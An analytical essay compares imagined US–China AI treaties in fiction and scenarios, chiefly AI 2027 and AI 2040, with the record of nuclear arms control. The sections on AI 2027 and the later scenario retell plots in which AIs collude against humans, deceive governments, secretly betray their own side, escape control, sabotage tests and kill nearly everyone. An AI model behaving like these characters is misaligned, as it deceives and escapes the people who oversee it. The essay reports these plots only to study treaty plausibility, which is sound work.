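# Sudden AI treaties in fiction compared with how arms control agreements formed

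## What is compared, and by what measures

Arms control is when rival governments agree to limit weapons or activities connected with them. Most of its modern history concerns nuclear arms. In the 2020s, writers on artificial intelligence began to imagine something similar for AI. Their accounts of the coming years often include a deal between the United States and China, concluded within a year or so, that covers nearly all advanced AI work in both countries. Nuclear diplomacy was much slower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's countries renounce nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968, nearly 23 years after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

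The contrast is real but a little unfair, because the imagined timeline usually starts when a president decides to seek a deal, while the nuclear timeline above starts when a new weapon first destroyed a city. One example is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American research group. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, place the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the American president and Xi Jinping are already haggling over a ban under the new regime by 2031. A fair comparison has to start both timelines at the same kind of event and consider how much each agreement covered.

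Most of the imagined treaties limit compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI systems. The limits are meant to delay or prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

### Scenarios and their purposes

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of an imagined future. Its author may intend it as a forecast, a recommendation or a story, and different objections apply to each.

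*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy" rather than exhortation. Its writers worked one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started again. They used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people to correct their work. Critics can fault a forecast for being improbable, but the writers already acknowledge that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. Any diplomacy that depends on that progress is subject to the same uncertainty. They wrote the "slowdown" ending, which closes with an American bargain with China's AI, after the other ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Hope therefore partly guided what they chose to depict.

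The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". Because it does not claim that governments will adopt the plan, their probable refusal is not an objection to it. Two other objections do apply. The plan may be unworkable, meaning that it would fail even if governments adopted it, or unreachable, meaning that no believable path leads to it from present politics. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped to write both scenarios, explains that the United States makes good decisions "by narrative fiat", while other countries must behave believably. The plan therefore assumes that Washington offers a deal, but readers can test its claim that Beijing would accept. This division is hard to follow in practice, and one complaint in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that a reader cannot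 tell which parts of the plan are predictions and which are hopes.

Writing a story about a treaty does not mean the writer thinks it likely or advisable. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew entries from 144 teams, each of which had to describe a world in 2045 with strong AI, including a year-by-year timeline from 2022. The organisers told entrants that worldbuilding "is not prediction" but that their worlds had to be believable and internally consistent. They also required every entry to have the United States, the European Union and China keep a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, with no major war. Because the rules already required peace, an entrant could put a treaty anywhere on the timeline without showing why rivals signed it.

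Planners use the word "scenario" in a different sense. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting futures, against which officials can test policies. The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* treats comparing several plausible futures as the defining feature of the method. These sets of futures deliberately leave out policy responses (the British one assumes no intervention by the UK government), so they are of little use for studying how a treaty might form.

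The best argument for using scenarios as evidence about treaties comes from the people who write them. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a policy proposal write out a plausible future in which the proposal helps, asking at each step what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. For instance, countries that sign an AI agreement will probably look for ways to break out of it. The group found a mistake of its own this way while drafting *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers, but noticed that much of the technology needed to check such a pause did not exist. They then added a crash programme to build it earlier in the plot.

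That is a useful discipline, but the group also notes its drawbacks. A scenario follows one path and does not mark which steps its author is sure of. Describing a future in detail also makes it seem more likely, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A smooth fictional negotiation is therefore weak evidence that a real one would go smoothly. But it can show what its author had to put in place to make the deal believable, and we can check those conditions against history.

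### How governments make a treaty, and how they check it

A government proposes a treaty, and if the talks succeed, the negotiators settle a text. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, calls this formal act of fixing a treaty's form and content "adoption". Representatives then sign. For most arms treaties, signing shows that a government intends to join but does not yet bind it to the whole text. Ratification binds it. The government first obtains whatever approval its own law requires (in the United States, the consent of two thirds of the Senate), then formally declares its consent to be bound.

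Even then the treaty may have no legal force. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that the text usually sets the date of entry into force, often a certain time after a fixed number of states have ratified. A country that did not sign can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, which is based on the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*.

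These steps take time, and governments can fail at any of them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it and it never entered into force. A faster route is "definitive signature", which DIRCO lists among the acts by which a state can bind itself and which skips ratification. A scenario in which two leaders announce a deal that takes effect at once either relies on definitive signature, which brings less domestic backing, or leaves out ratification by mistake.

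Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps the agreement. In on-site inspections, foreign inspectors enter a state's territory, where they can count warheads, take samples or fix seals to equipment. National technical means work from outside its borders, using satellites to photograph missile silos and shipyards and seismometers to detect underground explosions. A state can use its satellites without permission, but they show only what is visible from outside. Inspectors can look inside buildings, so a government that keeps military secrets there may refuse to admit them.

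The same distinction applies to AI. *Introducing Plan A* points out that most advanced chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and have power plants to match. A satellite can find such a building but can't show what the chips inside are computing, and an agreement about dangerous training runs depends on knowing that.

### Six measures

Formation time is the time from the first official proposal on a subject to the signing of an agreement on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, but it does not count as an official proposal because it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a private body. Nor does the appeal in *AI 2040* for what Axios'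 *First look* (2026) reported as a "verified slowdown". By this definition, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about ten years to form, less than the figure given at the beginning, because the count starts in 1958, when Ireland first raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations.

The second clock runs from the triggering crisis to signature. A triggering crisis is an event that moves leaders to agree, such as an accident, an attack or a near-war. The two clocks can differ greatly, because governments sometimes talk for years without result and then sign within months of a crisis. Scenario writers tend to show only those last months, which makes the agreement look faster than any real counterpart, even when the months themselves are realistic.

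The speed at which an agreement forms means little unless its scope is also considered. A comprehensive agreement puts a whole technology under common rules, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. A narrow agreement limits a single activity, place or weapon type and does not restrict the rest of the competition. The draft by Scher and colleagues is comprehensive because it would restrict both the scale of AI training and some kinds of AI research, though it would leave current applications in use. Comparing its imagined speed with that of a narrow treaty would make that speed seem more plausible than it should.

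The number of parties matters because two governments can negotiate in private, while a hundred need a conference. The count includes only those that negotiated or signed at the outset, because others may join for decades afterwards. The next measure is how compliance was verified, whether by on-site inspection, by national technical means, or not at all.

The last measure is whether the agreement lasted, and the answer again depends on the starting date. *Introducing Plan A* says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted "barely" two years. That is about right if the count runs from January 2016, when the parties began to carry out the deal, to the American withdrawal in May 2018. If it starts in July 2015, when they concluded the deal, the figure is closer to three. The better test of durability counts from the date the parties became bound or began to act.

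### Six candidate conditions

Historians, theorists and scenario writers have offered many explanations for why rivals agree at one moment and not another, and six conditions cover most of them. We check every case for all six, but a given agreement may have formed without one or more of them.

- *Shared danger.* Governments have little reason to limit themselves unless each fears the unchecked competition more than it values the chance of winning.
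- *Acceptable relative position.* A government will resist a text that freezes it in second place or strips it of a lead, so agreement may be easier at parity, a balance in which neither side has a lead that an agreement would lock in or take away.
- *Tolerable verification.* Each side must be able to catch serious cheating without exposing secrets that it values more than the agreement.
- *Groundwork.* Negotiators who already have draft texts, technical studies and working channels to the other side can finish in weeks what would otherwise take years.
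- *Domestic support.* Legislatures, armed forces, industries and voters can block an agreement that leaders have signed, or undo it later.
- *A triggering crisis.* A frightening event can push a subject to the top of leaders' business and make concessions defensible at home that were not so before.

The conditions can conflict with each other. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects, "Common danger does not resolve disagreements over relative power." Washington and Beijing may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree over who keeps the lead. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the leader's growing advantage drives other countries to seek a deal but also gives the leader less reason to grant one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal gives up the American lead and that its verification could leak sensitive information.

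Other conditions reinforce each other. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in a crisis, and then goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, neither a crisis nor groundwork achieves much without the other. Historical cases can test this idea.

### Few cases, and a lopsided record

Great powers have made perhaps two dozen major arms agreements with each other since 1945, depending on what one counts. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, which is more than the number of cases, so no tally can isolate the effect of any one condition. The cases are also not independent. The same two governments signed many of them, often through the same officials, and each text borrowed from the one before. Detailed histories of single negotiations can partly make up for this, because they show what the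 participants were worried about when they acted, though participants also make their motives look neater in memoirs.

The other hazard is that signed treaties leave a much better record than abandoned ones. Governments publish a signed text, hold review conferences on it and commission its history, while an abandoned proposal may leave only a few memoranda. This distorts estimates of how quickly treaties form as well as how often proposals succeed. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, but governments have never concluded one. Unfinished treaties like this have no formation time, so they are left out of any average, which makes it too short.

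The same problem applies to crises, since people tend to call a crisis a trigger only if an agreement followed. The Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers, fought on their border in 1969 but reached no arms control agreement with each other for some twenty years. A list of treaties and the crises that preceded them would leave that case out.

Documents can also make an abandoned scheme look closer to adoption than it was. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of atomic diplomacy from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad but "tenuous and cynical" support. A government may endorse a plan because it expects the other side to refuse, and the public record will still show an endorsement.

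## Treaties in fiction, from H. G. Wells to AI 2027

H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) imagined a sudden agreement on atomic weapons before any existed. In the novel, scientists learn to release the energy of the atom, and in the 1950s the great powers fight a war with bombs that keep exploding long after they land. With cities burning across the world, the French ambassador in Washington persuades the surviving rulers to meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. They declare themselves the government of the whole world instead of bargaining over limits on bombs, and the young king of England gives up his crown. A Balkan king pretends to join but hides some bombs and sends an aeroplane to destroy the council. The council's aircraft bring it down, and the king dies trying to recover the rest of his bombs.

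In Wells's novel, war triggers the agreement, and a single conference settles it. The people of the bombed cities suffer before it is reached, while the rulers lose only thrones and sovereignty. Wells made the deal believable by first destroying what rulers normally defend, so no country has a lead left to protect and no parliament or army is in a position to object. This let him go straight to a comprehensive agreement with hardly any groundwork.

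The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, a year before he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He later campaigned for disarmament, and in 1961 he published *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a fictional history of how disarmament came about. Its narrator says the world escaped atomic war several times between 1960 and 1985, mostly by luck. American and Soviet biologists at a joint institute in Vienna learn to communicate with dolphins, which turn out to be cleverer than people. The dolphins' discoveries earn the institute a fortune, which it spends on a television programme about political problems and on winning over politicians. The superpowers agree to disarm in the late 1980s, and citizens on each side help to police the agreement by reporting their own government's violations.

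Szilard's agreement takes more than 25 years, and neither a single crisis nor a defeat in war brings it about. The institute's profits pay for much of the persuasion. The dolphins contribute advice that neither superpower can dismiss as the other's propaganda. Szilard did not take the dolphins too seriously. His narrator mentions a suspicion that the scientists thought of everything themselves and used the dolphins as cover. In *AI 2027*, computers fill the role that the dolphins have in Szilard's story.

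### A contest that required peace

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held a contest for imagined futures with AI that had to include a peaceful 2045. Entrants were asked for at least two events and one figure for each year from 2022 to 2045, or at least 48 events in total. They could skip years, but the judges would mark them down, and a timeline of fewer than ten years meant disqualification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, had to have existed for at least five years by 2045, so whatever made it safe had to be in place by about 2040. Entrants could explain their timelines by answering set questions in under 250 words each.

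*A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (2022), by the futurist David Wood, writing as dw2, gives its 2034 agreement on AGI one sentence. A bloc of 90 countries, the D90, agrees to impose rules against the accidental creation of dangerous AGI. The year's other event is the arrival of factories that build things atom by atom. Wood describes crises just as briefly. In a single entry for 2024, terrorists release an engineered virus, Iran and Israel fight a cyber war, and governments commit themselves to preventing a recurrence. The promise evidently fails, because a cyber battle over Taiwan follows in 2028, and governments then commit themselves "more seriously than before". The broken promise is one of the timeline's more realistic details, but the short entries leave no room to explain why the next one held.

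Wood says a little more in his answers to the set questions, posted as *Timeline to 2045* (2022). The conflicts of the 2020s produce a "never again" mood, and a new generation of leaders agrees to let independent AI systems monitor all work on weapons of mass destruction. Cryptographic techniques convince the public that nobody can misuse the surveillance. Wood models the agreement on earlier ones that, he says, brought regular independent monitoring of chemical and biological weapons. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none because governments never agreed on how to verify it.

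It is also unclear whether the rivals in Wood's scenario agree to anything. The D90 grew out of a club of leading democracies, and China hesitates over multi-party politics until the mid-2030s. Any group that evades the AGI rules, inside the D90 or outside it, faces economic sanctions strict enough to shut it down. If China is outside the D90 in 2034, the rules are closer to an ultimatum than a treaty.

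Jackson Wagner's entry contains the contest's clearest example of a crisis that leads to a treaty. In 2038, AI systems advising the American and Chinese forces around the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive positions, and each recommendation provokes another. For about a day each country wrongly believes the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. Two years after this "Flash Crash War", the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge their leading AI projects into one international programme, suppress advanced research outside it and control the supply of chips.

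Two years sounds quick for an agreement of that scope, but the groundwork in Wagner's story begins in 2024, when a Chinese campaign to automate local government sets off a worldwide competition to govern better. By 2038 officials have AI analysts and prediction markets (markets in which people bet on future events) to help them understand the danger. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner credits a "more-capable civilization" with making the coordination possible. But he wrote that the real world will probably not be so lucky, and he warned readers not to treat his story or any other entry as proof that things will turn out fine. His reason was covid-19, which most governments handled badly even though experts had described the danger in detail for decades.

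Two other prize-winning entries have no sudden treaty. In one, by seven researchers at Cambridge, a single AI system called Core Central helps to run governments and services almost everywhere by 2045. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, one of the researchers describes "almost like an unintentional cooperation", in which some countries adopt the system because it is useful and others join when they notice the benefits. The timeline ends with a vote on merging all countries still to come. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), an account by one of the two Cambridge centres involved, the AI itself creates a United Nations agency to check its decisions against the world's different values, but only after it is running.

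In *Hall of Mirrors*, the third-place entry, one company keeps the world's only AGI in quarantine, and screens and monitors even the people who listen to music the AGI has composed. Few others try to build one, because most people cannot tell an AGI from the lesser systems they already use. On the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about the entry, its main creator, Michael Vassar, calls the plot "extremely contrived", because people would be very unlikely to handle AGI carefully enough to survive if it arrived as fast as it does in his story. He also describes his world as unstable, because it will eventually need a more permanent solution than secrecy.

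| Entry | Trigger | Year of agreement | Parties | Interval from trigger | Verification or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | False alarm between the US and China, 2038 | 2040 | The superpowers | 2 years | Control of chip supply, suppression of outside research |
| dw2 (Wood) | Conflicts from 2024 to 2028 | 2032 (monitoring), 2034 (AGI rules) | Blocs of 40, then 90 countries | 4 and 6 years from the last conflict | AI surveillance, economic sanctions |
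| Core Central | None: countries join for the benefits | None by 2045 | Nearly all countries, one at a time | Does not apply | UN agency with human and AI staff |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | None | None | One company | Does not apply | Quarantine, screening of people exposed to the AGI |

Short fiction outside the contest can compress events further. *A Technogeographic Analysis of the 2034 Summit of Seoul*, by Goff-Eldredge, a physicist who works on solar energy, is written as a historian's article from 2056. In the story, AGIs emerge in the world's economies in 2034, leaders gather in Seoul the same year, and their accords still govern AGI development 22 years later. Because a historian can take the accords' existence for granted, the writer doesn't have to make the negotiation convincing.

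### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is more useful than the contest entries because it describes the bargaining month by month, including talks that fail. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain, an American company ahead of its Chinese rival DeepCent, discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is probably misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

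In the ending of AI 2027 where the AI race continues, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is advising the American government and armed forces. DeepCent's model has different goals, but the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. The AIs then propose the treaty that ends the arms race they caused.

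In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to end their arms build-up. Each replaces its own AI with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to want both nations to flourish. Inspectors watch as America replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5, and China follows a similar procedure. The only real compromise is between the two AIs, which have given Consensus-1 their own goals. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

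In the ending where the committee votes to slow down, humans try to negotiate first. By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead by being cautious, and the two countries' models are about equally capable. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute, so China expects to fall hopelessly behind. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merger of the two research programmes and an international regulator. AI 2027 calls the obstacle "not technical but political". Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the monitoring technology to ensure that the other complies, although engineers on both sides have already been working on it. The talks produce nothing, and Washington tightens its export controls.

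By February 2028 the Americans are ahead again. Their new model, Safer-3, sets out three options for the president: do nothing, race to crush China, or make a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. He decides to race. A summit in June fails over verification. The Americans claim China's model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run American-designed tests in their own data centres. The model passes, and the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests.

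In the most believable diplomacy in *AI 2027*, AIs negotiate instead of humans. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts America's latest model, Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray it. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They also write a second, public treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about both treaties, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public one.

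Consensus-1 enforces both treaties. The AIs design chips that can run nothing else, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. The AIs do not need to find every chip, because once most of the computing power on both sides runs Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own machines in a civil war.

The treaty works well as a story because it removes three obstacles at once. Consensus-1 replaces inspectors whom neither side would admit and makes promises binding between governments that don't trust each other, while the AIs' calculation of relative strength replaces haggling over who keeps the lead. But each solution assumes a means of verification that was missing in June. China's leaders could not verify one American-designed test then, yet in July they accept an enforcement system that American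 AI helped design, because the AI they already trust recommends it.

The treaty harms China's rulers far more than the American government. Under its terms, both governments give up the freedom to run whatever AI they like. The American vice president, who is running for president, gains in the polls. In 2030, after pro-democracy protests, the Chinese government falls in a coup that the superintelligences had been planning for years, and a world government forms under American control. China's rulers therefore lose their state by signing the treaty, a risk they did not know they were taking.

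The July agreement comes about seven months after the December talks. By the measures set out earlier, that is a very short formation time for a very broad agreement between two parties. The story includes no ratification, and chip factories start converting in August without a Senate vote. The treaty is also a strange kind of arms control, since the robot economy keeps growing exponentially throughout. It does far more to settle who will do the enforcing than to limit what anybody builds.

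### A faster treaty, and an ending that nobody published

Agreement comes even sooner in a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026). Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments. On 4 December 2027 Iranian drones hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to the leading American AI company, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI progress continues. By the end of the month the United States, China and the few other countries with significant compute have signed a treaty. The AIs again settle the real terms among themselves, and this time the misaligned ones get three quarters of space.

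In this story, unlike in *AI 2027*, the treaty does immediate economic damage. Compliant chips will take nearly a year to make, so governments must at first enforce the pause with crude measures that inspectors can easily check. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, making it impossible to train new models. AI companies ration their services, the economy is in disarray, and some people discuss leaving the treaty. Only the united advice of the AIs keeps governments in it until better verification equipment arrives. Without that advice, the plot would probably need another reason for voters and companies to tolerate the damage.

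Kokotajlo says the upheaval followed by a "Grand Treaty" seems to him "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. This is weak support, because the players don't have to persuade a legislature, cut an army's budget or risk their careers, and they know the game will end soon. The exercises are better evidence of what informed people think leaders should do than of what leaders would do.

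*AI 2027* is a forecast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that they hope the events it depicts never happen. They found the slowdown ending harder to write than the other one because it had to get from a difficult starting point to a good outcome. One of the scenario's writers later said online that the team had also tried to write an ending closer to one they would endorse, in which people drive the treaty. In this ending, both countries' leading projects stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment. The governments sign a pause on AI smarter than humans, enforced through control of compute much as in the published scenario, and researchers then take one to twenty years or more to make such AI safe. People around the world eventually get a say in what it should be for. The team left this ending out because they struggled to make it feel realistic, though *AI 2040* later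 attempted something similar.

These writers know the technology well and had rehearsed the diplomacy many times, yet they still found it easier to imagine two governments trusting a machine than trusting each other. Their difficulty shows what they think agreement requires, but not how likely a treaty negotiated by humans is. One reader replied that people would once have laughed at a forecast that Europe's empires would accept their colonies' independence, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. Both happened, so a plot can sound absurd and still come true, but one could defend any implausible treaty the same way. To apply these precedents to AI, one would have to know what made the imperial governments and Moscow give way, and whether Washington and Beijing are under similar pressure.

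## The US–China deal in AI 2040, and the dispute over it

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is the group's attempt to imagine a treaty arranged by people rather than machines. It covers each year from 2027 to 2040, runs to 90 pages as a PDF according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, and has over a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and covert projects. It is probably the most detailed AI treaty anyone has imagined. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it, at the most basic level, an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI jointly, so that neither has to cut corners for fear that the other will.

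The plan assumes good judgement only from the US government. Astral Codex Ten notes that other governments try to thwart America when doing so serves their interests.

The writers do not expect the deal to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance at 3 to 15 per cent, and that their own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The summary of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox gives a slightly higher range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the difference. The plot requires the deal to hold from 2029 to 2040. If Friedman's figures are right, a signed deal would have about an even chance of staying sound for that long.

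### From the alarms to the pause

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency act in 2027, but the companies keep racing. The government then has several "Mythos moments", shocks like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused in Washington in 2026. Officials conclude that they have lost control of events, but analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it.

In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if present trends slow somewhat, AI companies could by then be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces. The candidates argue over whether to race through an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Those who want to race can go at full speed (Plan D), give up some of the American lead for safety (Plan C) or sabotage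 China's projects to gain time (Plan B). Those who don't can seek a deal with China (Plan A) or shut down advanced AI development (Plan S). *AI 2040* does not name the winner, but the new president carries out their campaign policy.

In 2029 the US and Chinese governments reach a deal. Each publicly declares its compute, and the whole world stops training new models, though companies can keep running existing ones. Training resumes only after a long negotiation, when the parties agree on "total research transparency". AI companies must publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, while customers' conversations with the models stay largely private. A body called the Consortium decides which of the published techniques are too dangerous to use. Each country still regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does.

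How long the deal takes to form therefore depends on which agreement one counts. The pause arrives within about a year of the election, which is very fast. The rules that replace it take longer, and leaders are still haggling over a ban in 2031. Splitting the deal this way makes the speed more believable, since governments have to settle much less for a temporary pause than for a permanent regime. But the pause is still drastic, because it applies to every AI company in the world before anyone knows the terms on which work will restart.

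Through the early 2030s the two countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of top human experts. By then AI does most paid work, and an economy that doubles every year could give one country a crushing advantage over another. The parties therefore cap growth and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all of them can monitor. The agreement, which began with data centres, now governs most of the physical economy and covers far more than any nuclear arms agreement has.

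### Finding the chips, and holding them hostage

The deal depends on each side knowing where the other's chips are. New chips are easier to track, according to Astral Codex Ten, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and put auditors in the factories. To find the chips that already exist, they look for the largest data centres and trace the rest through manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them.

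The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the group calls "whitesites". Auditors from the rival country check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment does not exist yet, but Scott Alexander thinks it could be ready in only one or two years. Kokotajlo's team estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

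The group assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden all of the missing 1.5 per cent and is using it to train a military AI. The group calculates that a project that small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Much depends on this number, and the group describes its modelling of covert projects as a "current best guess" in a later post, also titled *Plan A*, that proposes further research.

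The plan has a second safeguard because a pause in research does not stop companies from making chips. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down after several years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute and go much faster. He wants a breakdown to return everyone to roughly where they started. So China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal dissolves, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese sites, and China wrecks its own machines rather than lose them. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted permission.

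The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could always strike back.

### Why China would sign, and why the halt is temporary

In the scenario, China has reason to agree because it is losing the race and shares Washington's worries about social disruption and loss of control. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an enforced tie, which is better for China than the defeat it would otherwise expect.

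Because the United States leads in AI, it needs a different motive for a deal. Kokotajlo argues that AI threatens its owners more than nuclear weapons ever did. A president cannot use warheads to win a domestic political struggle, and warheads will not turn on him. Kokotajlo thinks AIs more likely than not would turn on him under current conditions. He compares the plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which he sees the leading power restraining itself to get a deal. The comparison is loose, because that treaty let the leading power keep its weapons.

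Alexander gives three reasons against simply stopping for good, and the first comes from the history of arms control. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the Iran deal held for far less. If governments don't use the time a pause gives them, they will probably be back where they began when it ends. His other reasons are that a hidden project will eventually succeed, and that chips and algorithms will keep improving until someone can train a dangerous AI on a few scattered machines that no inspector would find.

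The START treaties are a fairly encouraging precedent for a plan that needs eleven years, but they limited weapons that the two sides built and retired slowly. *AI 2040* requires the same patience from countries whose economies are doubling every year.

Others think the writers should have chosen Plan S. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but hopes it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, Kokotajlo conceded that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

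### Who keeps the lead

Friedman accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI. He objects that *AI 2040* gets China to sign by giving it most of what it would want, including access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because they can only check whether each side is keeping its promises.

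Tom Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan, describes how large the concession is in an essay for Forethought. By 2040 in the scenario, America's share of the world's compute has fallen from about 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent, while China's has risen from about 8 per cent to 20 per cent. America's lead has therefore shrunk from ten to one to less than two to one. China also has the best algorithms, since everyone has published them, and probably the best chip technology. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Davidson thinks the concession is worth considering because the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, though few senators would find that argument easy to make to voters.

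Friedman also doubts the account of Chinese motives. The group's answers to common questions suggest that the Communist Party has not yet understood what superintelligence would mean, and will want a deal once it does. But Chinese leaders might understand this and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. Kokotajlo has conceded that his explanation of why China would sign is much weaker if China catches up, or does not realise that falling a few months behind could be fatal. He adds that America would then have more reason to want a deal, which is true, but that would make China the reluctant side instead.

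In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), responds to the claim that China would accept equality with America but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. If that is so, he says, there is probably no bargain that both sides would accept, because even a wise and cooperative American government could not agree to equality without getting a lot else in return. But he also argues that the gains from a deal would be large, and that many agreements looked impossible for the same reason until they were signed. This is a reason not to rule a deal out, but it is weakened by his not counting the deals that looked impossible and turned out to be.

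Friedman also objects that the plan goes from immature prototypes to reciprocal inspections and worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the group says in its own assessment that core work on verification has not started or is not on track. He finds the scenario's portrayal of the two governments implausible as well. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and the owners of private data centres, and a formal treaty would also need the Senate's approval. Friedman says the scenario in effect assumes that the American government can command industry as China's does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America is.

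The group can reply that the exercise assumes America makes good decisions, but this covers only what a president chooses. Senate procedures and the years needed to build an inspectorate would slow even a wise president. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a stronger defence. He says the plan still works fairly well when governments carry it out badly or in part, because most of its benefit comes from verification and transparency. Friedman would also start with those. He favours notifications, access to declared civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, all with the option to withdraw. He regards Plan A as a distant endpoint that such narrow agreements might reach.

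### A deal without a rulebook

Another critic noticed that *AI 2040* explains at length how each government would watch and punish the other, but says little about how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a training method is forbidden when most nations think it unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power. The critic suspects the gap exists because two parties cannot outvote each other and neither superpower would give smaller countries the casting vote.

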